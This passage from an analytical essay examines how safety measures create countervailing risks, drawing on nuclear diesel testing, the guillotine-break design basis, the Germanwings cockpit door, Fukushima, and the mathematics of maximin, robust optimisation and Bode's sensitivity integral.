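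Plants typically ran the test every month, often on a cold engine that nobody had oiled beforehand. In December 1983 the NRC sent all operating plants a letter, *Fast Cold Starts of Diesel Generators* (1983), about "widespread concern" in the industry that this was wearing the engines out. The NRC asked for data before deciding whether to change the rules. Seven months later, in *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability* (1984), its staff told plants that cold fast starts caused "premature diesel engine degradation" and asked what each plant was doing to reduce them.

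Worn diesels matter most in a station blackout, when a plant loses outside power and its diesels also fail, leaving it with no AC power. The 1984 letter listed diesel reliability as one of the main factors in this risk. By wearing the diesels, the American tests for a guillotine break had made plants somewhat less ready for a blackout. The Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011 later showed how bad a blackout can be. Weaver and colleagues write that the available evidence suggests the earthquake broke no main coolant pipes. But the tsunami disabled the diesels serving four of the reactors, and fuel melted for lack of cooling.

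How much less ready is hard to say. In the late 1970s, emergency diesels at operating plants started successfully about 94 times in 100, according to NRC's *Item B-56*, a summary of the problem and its resolution. The goal for new plants was 99 in 100. The gap sounds small, but what matters is the chance of failure, which was 6% instead of 1%. Suppose that a plant has two diesels, needs only one of them, and that they fail independently:

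- at 0.94 reliability, both fail with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, or about 1 in 280
- at 0.99 reliability, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The first plant is 36 times more likely to have no working diesel. (Real engines can share a fault, such as bad fuel, so both figures are too optimistic.)

Fast starts explain only part of the gap. In a Pacific Northwest Laboratories study of 1,984 diesel failures between 1965 and 1984, summarised by Beckjord, vibration, thermal shock and extreme loading accounted for 27%. Fast starts would contribute most to this group of causes. Faults in manufacture or installation accounted for 18%, engine-room conditions such as dust, humidity and contaminated fuel for 17%, and maintenance errors for 9%. The remedies that the NRC considered for the 94% figure included air dryers and dust-tight covers for electrical contacts,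 which have nothing to do with how fast an engine starts. Scheduled overhauls also did harm. The study found that failures became more likely after them, so the researchers advised plants to overhaul an engine only when its condition called for it.

The monthly test was also a poor way to tell whether a diesel was becoming less reliable. If reliability fell from 98% to 92%, it could take a year or more of test results to notice, and even a sensitive rule would detect the change only 60% of the time. The researchers recommended bringing the engine up to speed over about 30 seconds, loading it gradually, and recording about 50 measurements of its condition. The experts they consulted thought this would adequately test every component except possibly some relays, which plants could check electronically.

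After the 1984 letter, plants could limit cold fast starts to one every six months. They still had to do fast starts in the other months, but could warm and oil the engine first. The NRC settled the wider reliability problem in 1993 with new guidance on testing and maintenance. This was a good outcome for critics of worst-case focus because engineers noticed the harm, measured it and mostly removed it. Plants changed only the test and kept their defence against the guillotine break.

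### Replacing one accident with many probabilities

The broader remedy was to estimate how likely each accident was, as well as checking whether a plant could survive a chosen one. The Reactor Safety Study used probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a pipe break or a loss of outside power. For each event, they trace what happens if each safety system or operator succeeds or fails. They multiply the probabilities along each path, then add the results for all paths that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency.

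One path might run as follows. Suppose that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, that both diesels then fail with the probability of 0.0036 calculated above, and that one time in ten nobody restores power before the fuel overheats. The path contributes

0.05 × 0.0036 × 0.1 = 0.000018

core damage events a year, or about 1 in 56,000. With diesels at 99%, it contributes 1 in 2 million. An engineer who looked only at the guillotine break would not see this difference. The method has its own weakness, since analysts have to think of a path before they can count it, and the chance that a confused operator turns off a pump is much harder to estimate than the chance that a pump fails.

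The NRC decided in 1995 to use the method more widely, alongside its older rules. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 then set out when a plant may change its design or procedures on the strength of a risk assessment. As NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2009) summarises the guide, a change must:

- be consistent with defence in depth, the practice of having several independent layers of protection
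- leave sufficient safety margins
- raise core damage frequency or risk by no more than a small amount
- come with monitoring of how well it works

The guide also told plants to use risk analysis to look for ways to reduce risk, not just to get rid of rules they found burdensome. The first two conditions protect against errors in the probabilities. If an analyst has overlooked a path to core damage, a second barrier may still stop the accident.

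### The transition break size

The NRC applied these ideas to the guillotine break in a proposed rule, 50.46a, published in 2005 and revised in 2009. The rule would have divided pipe breaks at a "transition break size". For breaks up to that size, plants would keep using the old cautious methods of analysis. Larger breaks would no longer be design-basis accidents. Plants would still have to cope with them, including the guillotine break, but could use more realistic assumptions to show that they can.

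To choose the dividing line, the NRC started with a panel of experts' conservative estimates of how often pipe breaks of different sizes occur, and looked for the size expected about once in 100,000 years. It then adjusted the result for operating experience and the layout of the pipes. NRC staff recalled at a 2025 meeting that a separate study had put the chance of an earthquake causing a larger break at around 1 in a million a year (*Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguard Regulatory Rulemaking, Policies and Practices*, 2025).

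NRC staff had estimated that raising a poor diesel's reliability from 93% to 97% would cut the frequency of core melt by about 2 in 100,000 a year. The experts put the frequency of breaks above the transition size at no more than about 1 in 100,000 a year. So even if every such break melted the core, preventing them all would reduce the frequency of core melt by less than a moderate improvement to a poor set of diesels. The ratio is only rough, because the two estimates come from different decades and methods, and the diesel figure applies to only about a quarter of the engines. But the comparison does suggest that in the 1980s additional engineering time was better used on the diesels than on the largest pipe.

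The NRC acknowledged that plants could use the new freedom in different ways. A plant might become safer by no longer fast-starting some of its diesels, or by adjusting its emergency systems to deal better with small breaks. It might also run the reactor at higher power, which could make it less safe. The proposal therefore required a risk assessment of all later changes to a plant. Changes that raised risk only minimally could go ahead without the NRC's review if they met its other criteria. The total increase in risk from larger changes had to stay small. If new evidence showed that large breaks were more common than experts had thought, plants might have to reverse their changes.

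In November 2006 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the NRC, recommended against issuing the rule as drafted. Most of the changes it wanted would have strengthened defence in depth for large breaks. It later asked for guidance on indirect failures too, such as an earthquake that brings down a pipe's supports. These worries are reasonable, because the plan depends on the estimated frequency of an event nobody has seen. The NRC revised the rule, then abandoned it, and withdrew the draft guidance in 2016.

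The idea came back a few years later, this time because companies wanted to use uranium fuel with higher enrichment and leave it in the reactor for longer. Such fuel may break into fragments and scatter during a loss-of-coolant accident, which makes the large-break rules harder to meet. At the 2025 meeting, NRC staff said they had revived the transition break size as part of new rules for this fuel.

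### Fifty years without a guillotine break

In their Idaho report of January 2026, Weaver and colleagues go further and recommend removing the guillotine break from the design basis altogether. They found no record of one in the main cooling system of any commercial reactor, in more than 20,000 reactor-years across 35 countries. In 2025 the NRC had issued draft guidance that would let individual plants apply for exemptions if they took extra precautions. Weaver and colleagues consider those precautions unnecessary and would prefer a general rule.

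Their physical argument is that the steel in these pipes is ductile, so a crack grows slowly and leaks before the pipe breaks. Plants can detect a leak of less than a gallon a minute and shut down. German regulators have accepted a version of this argument. Under their guidelines since 1981, designers calculate the forces on a plant's structures from an opening of 10% of the pipe's cross-section instead of a full break.

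Large pipes in nuclear plants have ruptured, though. An 18-inch pipe burst at the Surry plant in Virginia in 1986 and killed four workers, and a 22-inch pipe at Mihama in Japan killed five in 2004. Both were carbon-steel pipes outside the main cooling system, and corrosion had been thinning them for years. Weaver and colleagues reply that the main coolant pipes are made of tougher, more corrosion-resistant metal, and that proper inspection would have caught the thinning in both cases. This is fair, but the argument for relaxing the design rule then depends on proper inspection, and the pipe at Mihama had gone 28 years without it.

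The record of zero breaks sets only a loose upper limit on how often they happen. If breaks happen at a constant rate of λ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in N reactor-years is e^(−λN). That chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3/N, so with N = 20,000 the record rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion are both consistent with the record.

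The NRC's latest draft guidance shows why this matters. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the guidance would include an event in the design basis if it starts an accident at least once in 10,000 reactor-years. Events between that rate and once in a million reactor-years would receive a more realistic and less demanding analysis, and most rarer events would need none. In each case the NRC would use the upper end of a 95% confidence range, the same kind of bound as the one above.

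| Claim about the guillotine break | Reactor-years without one needed to support it |
|---|---|
| Rarer than 1 in 10,000 a year | 30,000 |
| Rarer than 1 in 1 million a year | 3 million |
| Rarer than 1 in 1 trillion a year | 3 trillion |

Experience alone is therefore not yet enough to remove the guillotine break from the design basis. The world's 400 or so reactors could supply the missing 10,000 reactor-years in about 25 years, but would need more than 7,000 years to supply enough for the second row. The calculation also assumes that all reactors have the same rate and that it stays constant as they age. Weaver and colleagues acknowledge that ageing is the largest gap in knowledge, especially if plants run for more than 80 years and several kinds of damage act on a pipe together.

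Anything stronger has to come from models of how pipes crack. Some of these give a frequency of around 1 in a trillion reactor-years, but at that level the main uncertainty is whether the model is complete. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that it omits some process that breaks pipes once in 100,000 years. That possibility alone adds 1 in 100 million a year, which is 10,000 times the model's estimate. Earthquakes are a real example. The older studies that Weaver and colleagues cite estimated the chance of a guillotine break from an earthquake at between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million a year, at least 100,000 times the figure for cracks alone. Weaver and colleagues think these estimates are too high, because plants have come through severe earthquakes with their pipes intact. Even 1 in a million a year would be low enough to move the break out of the design basis, though perhaps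 not low enough to let plants ignore it.

### Who gains from a smaller accident

The US Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Energy, which promotes nuclear power, sponsored the Idaho report. Its reviewers included staff of power companies, reactor manufacturers and the industry's trade association. These ties don't make the engineering wrong, and industry reviewers may know the pipes better than anyone, but the report's economic estimates deserve more caution. They put the lifetime cost of guillotine-break protection at hundreds of millions of dollars per plant, and Weaver and colleagues describe them as approximate and drawn from limited public data.

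For existing plants, most of that money is already spent. The largest gain would come from running reactors at higher power, since the guillotine-break calculation often limits how much heat the fuel may produce. Weaver and colleagues estimate that a 5% power increase would be worth about $212 million to a plant over 20 years, and that the whole American fleet could gain $4 billion to $10 billion. In 2009, the NRC gave raising reactor power as an example of a change that could increase risk. Weaver and colleagues also suggest that companies could spend the savings on inspecting old equipment or on cybersecurity, or return the money to shareholders. Returning it to shareholders would not improve safety, and they propose no rule to prevent it.

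On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a much wider revision of its regulations, which would add definitions of design-basis and beyond-design-basis events. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* estimates that the whole revision would save the industry and the regulator $1.86 billion. The president had ordered the NRC to concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". In July the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to send the commissioners a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

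The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards generally supported the proposal and agreed that some of the old rules were too conservative. But it warned that removing detailed requirements could introduce new weaknesses, and that such a broad and fast revision might leave rules that contradicted each other. It also suggested limiting the consequences of accidents within each frequency category. A regulator who relied on frequency thresholds alone would treat a rare nuisance and a rare catastrophe alike, and could make the opposite mistake of neglecting catastrophes, as managers did at BP's Texas City refinery when they watched injury rates and missed the danger of a major explosion.

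## Safeguards that create new hazards

American nuclear plants fast-started their diesel generators to prepare for a guillotine break, and this wore out engines they would need in a blackout. Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks like this one by whether they are of the same kind as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people.

| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
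| **Same people** | Risk offset | Risk substitution |
| **Different people** | Risk transfer | Risk transformation |

Dams can offset their own safety benefits by encouraging people to settle on flood plains. *Redistributing Risk* (Whipple, 1985) cites a study by Gilbert White that found this effect in a large dam-building programme. The dams held back most floods, but the occasional flood that got past them did more damage than floods had done before the programme began.

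Treating children's pyjamas with a flame retardant lowered the risk of burns but may have raised the risk of cancer, an example of risk substitution. In the early 1970s, American regulators hurriedly adopted a fire-safety rule, and manufacturers treated pyjamas with a chemical called Tris. About five years later, people began to worry that Tris could pass through the skin and cause cancer.

In a risk transfer, somebody else bears the same kind of harm. Jacques Lombard and Francis Fagnani compared nine systems for controlling the radioactive liquid and gas that French reactors release in normal operation. Whipple reports that with eight of the nine, the workers who installed or monitored the equipment received a larger dose of radiation than the system saved the public. With two, the workers' dose was 400 times the dose saved.

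Fuel-economy rules are an example of risk transformation, in which both the type of harm and the group at risk change. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of Graham and Wiener's book, reports that Graham's chapter on the American rules argued that they led to smaller cars, which protected people less well in crashes. The rules reduced a risk to everyone who breathes exhaust and increased a risk to people on the road. These are largely the same people, as Rascoff and Revesz acknowledge, so whether this counts as risk transformation depends on how finely an analyst divides the population.

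Who bears the new risk still matters, because total deaths don't measure fairness. Whipple sees nothing inherently wrong with the French systems, since workers and the public differ in what they know about the risk, whether they have agreed to it and whether they are paid to take it. Transferring risk to people who knew nothing about it would be harder to defend.

### Calculating the net effect

To judge a safeguard, an analyst has to put the good and bad effects together:

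net effect = fall in target risk − rise in countervailing risks + side benefits

Suppose a council can choose between two flood measures. Measure A would prevent three flood deaths a year and cause no harm. Measure B would prevent ten flood deaths a year but cause four deaths of another kind and, as a side benefit, prevent one other non-flood death. A would save 3 lives a year, and B would save a net 10 − 4 + 1 = 7. A council that followed the medical maxim "first, do no harm" would choose A, and four more people would die each year than under B. A weaker rule, that a measure must do more good than harm, would allow either measure and so would not help the council choose. Wiener made both points in 1998, using a version of the formula without side benefits.

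Wiener also warned against being cautious about only one side of the calculation. Suppose a chemical kills 10 people a year, and if regulators ban it, manufacturers will switch to a substitute that kills 15. An analyst who triples the first number to be cautious, but leaves the second alone, will report that the ban saves 15 lives a year. In fact, the ban causes five more deaths a year. Regulators who assume the worst about the target risk but wait for firm evidence about other risks can create a hazard this way without noticing.

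Side effects can also be overcounted. In 1979 Stuart Black and Friedrich Niehaus used West German data to estimate that building and installing $33 million worth of safety equipment causes harm equivalent to one death. Whipple quotes their conclusion that a measure costing more than this for each life it saves would increase total risk. But, as with the workers at toxic waste sites, only the increase in danger to the people who build and install the equipment counts, so the real limit is probably higher.

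A safeguard's side effects can have further side effects, so someone has to decide when to stop tracing them. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, suggests weighing how much studying a further effect could improve the decision against the cost and delay of the study.

### Driving instead of flying

After the hijackings of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is far more dangerous per mile. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in each of the twelve months after the hijackings with the average for the same month over the previous five years, and estimated that the switch had caused about 1,500 additional road deaths. That is about six times the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes.

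*Driving Fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) estimated that there were 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in total, after allowing for weather, road conditions and existing trends.

Most of this harm, if the estimates are right, came from public fear. But some probably came from stricter security, which made flying slower and more annoying. An earlier paper by the same three economists, *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel* (2007), found that screening checked baggage had reduced passenger numbers by about 6%. It estimated that the resulting extra driving killed about 130 people in the last three months of 2002.

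All these figures are uncertain. More than 42,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time, so 1,500 deaths is less than 4% of the total, and a slightly different baseline would change the estimate a lot. *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (Su et al., 2009) also questioned the explanation. It found no unusual increase in miles driven, and a rise in deaths mainly in the Northeast, where stress after the attacks may have made people drive worse. If this is right, many of the victims were not avoiding planes. It seems safe to say that swapping a flight for a long drive increased a traveller's risk, but any single estimate of the death toll is much less certain.

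### The locked cockpit door

Regulators also responded to the hijackings by requiring airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked the door and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Crew members can use an emergency code to open such a door from outside, but a pilot inside can block it, in case a hijacker has forced somebody to reveal the code. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in 2016 that the door's strength had made it impossible to enter the cockpit before the crash.

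This was a risk offset. The door protected passengers from hijackers who might crash the plane deliberately, but left them exposed to a pilot who might do the same. The harm came from the door working as its designers intended. Failures elsewhere also contributed. Two weeks earlier, a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for the co-pilot, but nobody had told the airline or the aviation authorities.

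How many of the Germanwings deaths the door caused is uncertain, because the captain might have got in and still failed to regain control. The benefit of reinforced doors is even harder to measure, because nobody can count the hijackings that did not happen. In *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), Stewart and Mueller assumed that the doors would prevent about 50 deaths a year in the United States. They cost $40 million a year, or $800,000 per life saved, which is cheap by the standards of safety regulation. If the assumption is roughly right, the American doors alone would offset a Germanwings crash every three years, but they would not if they prevent only one or two deaths a year.

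### Two safeguards after Fukushima

The Japanese authorities evacuated the area around the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Over the next fourteen months, the country's other reactors shut down, mostly for inspections after which they did not restart. The evacuation and the shutdowns each probably killed more people than radiation from the accident has.

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied how Japan's nuclear shutdown affected electricity prices and deaths. Power companies replaced nuclear electricity with imported fossil fuels, and prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. The increase depended on how much each region had relied on nuclear power, so the economists could compare regions. They estimated how much electricity use fell as prices rose, and then whether cold weather became more deadly where prices had risen.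 They concluded that higher prices caused about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which contain 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national figure would be about 4,600.

For comparison, they cited an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projection that radiation would eventually cause about 130. Judged by deaths alone, then, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three further accidents of that size in four years to justify a toll of 4,600, or about one to justify 1,280. Japan had run commercial reactors for 45 years before its first such accident. (This leaves out the misery of people who lost their homes, as well as deaths from the extra air pollution.)

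The link from prices to deaths is plausible but less direct than in the case of a locked door. The government was also urging people to save electricity, which may have led some to heat their homes less regardless of price. World fuel prices and a weaker yen also raised bills, so a slower or partial shutdown would not have avoided the whole increase. Wiener would also question whether these deaths count as a countervailing risk. He groups deaths that occur because a measure makes people poorer with triage, since any costly policy can cause them. Rascoff and Revesz count both as risk trade-offs, and the choice of label does not change how many deaths would result from a government's decision on whether to restart a reactor.

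Much of the harm from the evacuation came from poor execution. Staff moved frail patients out of hospitals and nursing homes in a hurry, sometimes on long bus journeys with little medical care. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura et al., 2013) found that the death rate among residents of five homes was 2.7 times as high as before the disaster. The results varied widely, from no clear increase in one home to a near tripling in another. The distance travelled made no meaningful difference, which suggests that the quality of care and preparation mattered more than the decision to leave. The total of 1,232 deaths is uncertain because it depends on officials' judgements about which deaths to attribute to the evacuation.

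### Closing vaccination clinics

In the spring of 2020, health officials in Africa had to decide whether to keep vaccinating children when a trip to a clinic might spread COVID-19. *Routine Childhood Immunisation during the COVID-19 Pandemic in Africa* (Abbas et al., 2020) modelled a six-month suspension. It estimated how many children would die before the age of five from diseases such as measles and whooping cough if they missed their vaccines, and how many people in their households would die of COVID-19 caught through clinic visits if vaccination continued.

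In the main scenario, continuing vaccination would prevent 84 child deaths for every COVID-19 death it caused, with an uncertainty range of 14 to 267. Nearly nine in ten of the COVID-19 deaths would be among people over 60. Suspending vaccination would therefore have been a risk transformation, protecting some older people from COVID-19 while exposing many more children to other diseases.

The ratio depends heavily on what happens after the clinics reopen. The main scenario assumed that the children would never get the vaccines they had missed. A more optimistic scenario assumed that they would catch up, so the only extra deaths came from measles outbreaks in the meantime. The ratio in that scenario was 3, with a range of 0.5 to 10, so a suspension might have saved lives overall. Catch-up campaigns usually reach some children and miss others, so the true ratio would probably fall between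 those of the two scenarios.

The study was a forecast that argued against a suspension, so no harm from one was observed. Vaccination did fall in 2020. The World Health Organization and UNICEF estimated that 23 million children worldwide missed basic vaccines that year, 3.7 million more than in 2019. Some clinics had closed, but parents were also afraid to attend, lockdowns made clinics harder to reach, and supply problems made vaccines harder to find. The fall is therefore evidence of harm from the pandemic and all the responses to it together, and shouldn't be blamed on a single safeguard.

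### How common such trade-offs are

People tend to collect the striking cases of safeguards doing harm, so these cases cannot show how often it happens. Whipple wrote in 1985 that nobody knew how common such harm was, but thought that many, if not most, safety measures worked without conspicuously shifting risk.

Medicine has the closest thing to a proper count of these harms. Wiener describes a Harvard study of more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State, which found that treatment had injured the patient in 3.7% of hospital stays. About one in seven of these injuries was fatal. At that rate, the whole country would have more than 150,000 such deaths a year, although many of the patients were already so ill that they might soon have died anyway. About 72% of the injuries involved no error by a doctor. Hospitals are still worth keeping open because they also save a great many lives.

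Graham and Wiener argued that we should expect regulation to cause unplanned harms more often than unplanned benefits, because an organised group can persuade officials to shift a risk onto people who have no voice in the decision. No comparable pressure produces unplanned benefits. Officials might even reduce those benefits to avoid giving something to people who had offered no support in return.

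Rascoff and Revesz reply that this could explain only transfers and transformations, since no group would lobby to swap one danger to itself for another. Lobbyists also have a reason to prefer rules with side benefits, because the people who gain may become allies. Many side benefits are also impossible to remove. For example, a strict limit on sulphur dioxide from power plants can also reduce greenhouse gases, whether or not anyone asked for that. On their evidence, I think Rascoff and Revesz have the better theoretical argument, but it does not show which kind of side effect is larger in practice.

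Wiener's later work puts more emphasis on side benefits. In his 2020 article, he says that a full analysis must include them and notes that the 1995 book mentioned them. *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification* (Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk, 2025) compares countervailing risks with the reduction in the target risk "plus co-benefits", and adds that finding a countervailing risk is not in itself a reason to leave the target risk alone.

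A dispute over American smog rules shows why the size of a side effect matters. Ground-level ozone damages the lungs, but it also blocks a little ultraviolet light. Opponents of a stricter ozone limit argued that cleaner air would mean more skin cancer and cataracts, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to consider this. In 2001 the agency judged the extra harm negligible beside the limit's health benefits, and too small to change its decision. Two economists, Randall Lutter and Howard Gruenspecht, objected that the agency had not given the evidence enough weight.

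In *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* (2008), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner examined many alleged risk trade-offs in environmental and health policy, including airbags, saccharin and chlorinated drinking water. For each, they asked why regulators acted, why the new risk emerged and how regulators could have avoided it. They concluded that only a small number were good examples of a trade-off. In some cases the new risk never materialised. In many others, a safer alternative was available when regulators made the decision.

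Graham and Wiener (2008) replied with a comment in the same issue of the *Journal of Risk Research*. Hansen and Tickner (2008) responded in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective*, and Graham and Wiener ended the exchange with a rejoinder, *Empirical evidence for risk-risk tradeoffs*. Wiener accepts that some of the examples are exaggerated, but in 2020 he still called such trade-offs pervasive.

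Hansen and colleagues disagree with Graham and Wiener partly about what counts as a trade-off. Suppose a regulator bans one chemical and industry switches to a worse one, although a safe one was on the market. Hansen and colleagues can say that this was no true trade-off, because nobody had to accept either risk. Graham and Wiener can say that their analysis would prevent this kind of mistake. For someone trying to reduce total expected loss, the avoidable cases matter most, because a different choice would have saved lives. Hansen and colleagues also argue persuasively that such cases are a reason to search harder for alternatives and a poor reason to do nothing. Their review doesn't show how common trade-offs are across all regulation, since it began with cases that somebody had already called trade-offs.

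### Risk-superior measures

Graham and Wiener call a measure "risk-superior" if it lowers several risks at once. Weakening an airbag saves some children but fails to protect some adults, so it only exchanges one risk for the other. Moving children to the back seat, one of the remedies Wiener describes, protects them without weakening the airbag for adults.

Wiener's best example comes from surgery. In mid-nineteenth-century Britain, between 25% and 60% of civilian amputations ended in death from infection, so a patient with gangrene had to choose between the dangers of the disease and those of the operation. In 1870 the surgeon Joseph Lister reported that deaths after amputation at one hospital had fallen from 45% to 15% since he began using antiseptics. But the antiseptics also damaged healthy tissue, and Lister spent two decades looking for gentler ones. Surgeons later reduced that problem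 by sterilising their instruments with heat before operating.

Such measures take time and money to develop, and they do not always exist when somebody has to decide. But some of the cases above had fairly cheap options. Nursing homes near Fukushima could have sheltered their residents until suitable transport and medical staff arrived, though the residents would have received a small dose of radiation. African clinics could vaccinate outdoors, or ask grandparents to stay away from the queue.

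The cockpit door has been harder to improve. Within days of the Germanwings crash, European regulators recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times, with a flight attendant stepping in when a pilot left. In 2016 they let each airline decide whether to do this. Germanwings' parent company, Lufthansa, dropped the practice the following year, arguing that it did not make flights safer and that it kept the door open longer and at more predictable times.

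## The mathematics of optimising for the worst case

The strongest cockpit door is the best at keeping out a hijacker, but it is also the hardest to break through when the pilot inside is the danger. Mathematicians and engineers have studied what a designer gives up by planning for one extreme case. Some of their results support the complaint that focusing on the worst case can worsen other risks, and others count against it. One result, from control theory, is easy to mistake for a law that total risk never changes.

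### The maximin rule

Under the maximin rule, only each option's worst outcome matters. Suppose that engineers can build a plant to design P or design Q, with these losses in millions of dollars:

| Design | Major accident | Common accident | Worst loss | Expected loss if 1% of accidents are major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30.3 |
| Q | 50 | 45 | 50 | 45.05 |

Under maximin the engineers choose Q, because its worst-case loss is 50 and P's is 60. But Q's loss is 10 lower than P's in only one accident out of a hundred and 15 higher in the other ninety-nine, so its expected loss is about 50% higher.

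Which design is better depends on p, the share of accidents that are major. The expected loss is 60p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 30p for P and 50p + 45(1 − p) = 45 + 5p for Q. The two are equal when 25p = 15, so p = 0.6, and Q is better only if more than 60% of accidents are major. The engineers don't need a good estimate of p, because almost any evidence would show that it is below 60%. The invented town had a harder problem, because its best choice depended on a very small probability that nobody could measure directly.

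Maximin compares designs only by their worst outcomes. If Q lost 59 in every accident, major or common, the engineers would still have to choose it. The choice also depends on which outcomes they list. If they add an earthquake that would cause a loss of 100 under either design, the worst losses are equal and maximin no longer favours Q. Philosophers disagree about when it is reasonable to use maximin, but it has the practical advantage of not requiring probabilities.

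### The price of robustness

Robust optimisation applies similar reasoning to plans with many uncertain quantities. The planner defines a range of conditions that might occur, called an uncertainty set, and looks for the best plan that works in all of them. Because this method ignores conditions outside the set and gives full weight to those inside it, however unlikely, much of the judgement about probability goes into deciding how large to make the set. Adversarial training, in which developers train an AI model on the most damaging inputs they can find, has the same form.

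In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim showed how to adjust it. In their numerical example, a planner chooses what to pack from 200 items, each with a value and a weight, to get the highest total value within a weight limit. Each weight may be wrong by up to 10%. A planner who prepares for every item to be at its heaviest at once has to leave some out, and loses 5.5% of the value.

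That combination is very unlikely, so Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose how many items, Γ (gamma), may be at their heaviest together. Γ ranges from 0, which gives no protection, to 200, which gives complete protection. With Γ at about 37, the planner loses only 1.5% of the value, and the chance of exceeding the weight limit is at most about 0.6%. Eliminating that remaining chance would lose more than twice as much value as the planner has already given up.

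The example supports moderate caution. Some protection against bad cases required little sacrifice, and only protection against the very worst required a lot. But the 0.6% figure assumes that the errors in the weights are independent. If one faulty scale had weighed everything, all 200 items could be too heavy at once, and a plan that allowed for 37 would fail. Two diesel generators can fail together in the same way if they share bad fuel. A planner also has to consider what happens if the load is too heavy, because a 0.6% chance that is easy to accept when the result is a second trip may be unacceptable when the result is a collapsed bridge.

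### Bode's sensitivity integral

The size of the trade-off in these examples depends on the particular numbers, but control theory has a trade-off that holds for a whole class of systems, whatever the designer does.

A feedback controller measures how far something has strayed from its target and pushes it back, as cruise control does with a car's speed. Some disturbances are slow, such as a long hill, and others are fast, such as a series of gusts. A disturbance's frequency, ω, is how fast it repeats, measured in radians per second (one full cycle is about 6.3 radians). The sensitivity at that frequency, |S(ω)|, is the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without feedback. Feedback removes nine-tenths of the error when |S| is 0.1 and triples it when |S| is 3.

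Feedback can make an error larger because corrections take time. In a shower with a long pipe, a person who feels cold turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, turns it further and is then scalded. If a disturbance alternates quickly enough, each correction arrives just as the disturbance has reversed and makes it larger.

In 1945 the American engineer Hendrik Bode published an equation for how much of this a designer must accept. For a loop that is stable without feedback, and whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies,

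∫₀^∞ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces the error and positive where feedback increases it. The integral adds up the logarithm over all frequencies, and the negative and positive parts must cancel. A designer who suppresses disturbances in one band of frequencies therefore amplifies them in another. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another.

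Suppose a designer cuts |S| to 0.1 over a band 10 radians per second wide. Since ln 0.1 is about −2.3, this contributes −23 to the integral, and the other frequencies have to contribute +23. If the designer spreads that +23 evenly over a band 20 radians per second wide, ln |S| there is 23/20, or 1.15, and |S| is about 3.2. Disturbances in that band become more than three times as large.

This trade-off can still greatly reduce the total disturbance. If the disturbances in the first band have a size of 100 and those in the second a size of 1, feedback changes them to 10 and 3.2. The integral is zero, but the total falls from 101 to about 13. Feedback is useful because designers can move the amplification to frequencies where disturbances are small, but it can increase the total if they misjudge which frequencies those are.

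### When the integral is zero

The response falls off fast enough if, roughly, it shrinks at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. Chen, in *Principles of feedback design*, also gives the result for slower fall-off. If the response shrinks only as fast as 1/ω, the integral is negative, and in simple cases feedback reduces disturbances at every frequency. Real machines usually have too much lag to escape the waterbed effect in this way. A motor's force, for example, takes time to change a speed and longer to change a position. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, relate the constraint to how much feedback speeds up the system's response.

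More advanced software does not remove the limit either. Bode's equation covers linear systems, in which doubling the disturbance doubles the response, but *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) describes later versions that use information theory. These versions apply to any controller that keeps the system stable and reacts only to what has already happened, including controllers that learn.

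Hardware limits prevent a designer from spreading the compensating amplification so thinly that nobody notices it. Over 1,000 radians per second, the +23 in the example would mean an |S| of only about 1.02. But *Respect the Unstable*, a well-known lecture by the control engineer Gunter Stein (1989), explains that keeping |S| just above 1 over such a wide range requires the machine to respond precisely and predictably at every frequency in it. Real hardware stops doing that above some frequency, called the available bandwidth, because metal bends, computers take samples only so often and hydraulic rams can move only so fast. Nearly all of the amplification therefore has to happen below the available bandwidth.

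The printed version, Stein (2003), compares a designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it. Stein worried that engineers who left the digging to optimisation software would not check where the dirt went.

### Unstable systems

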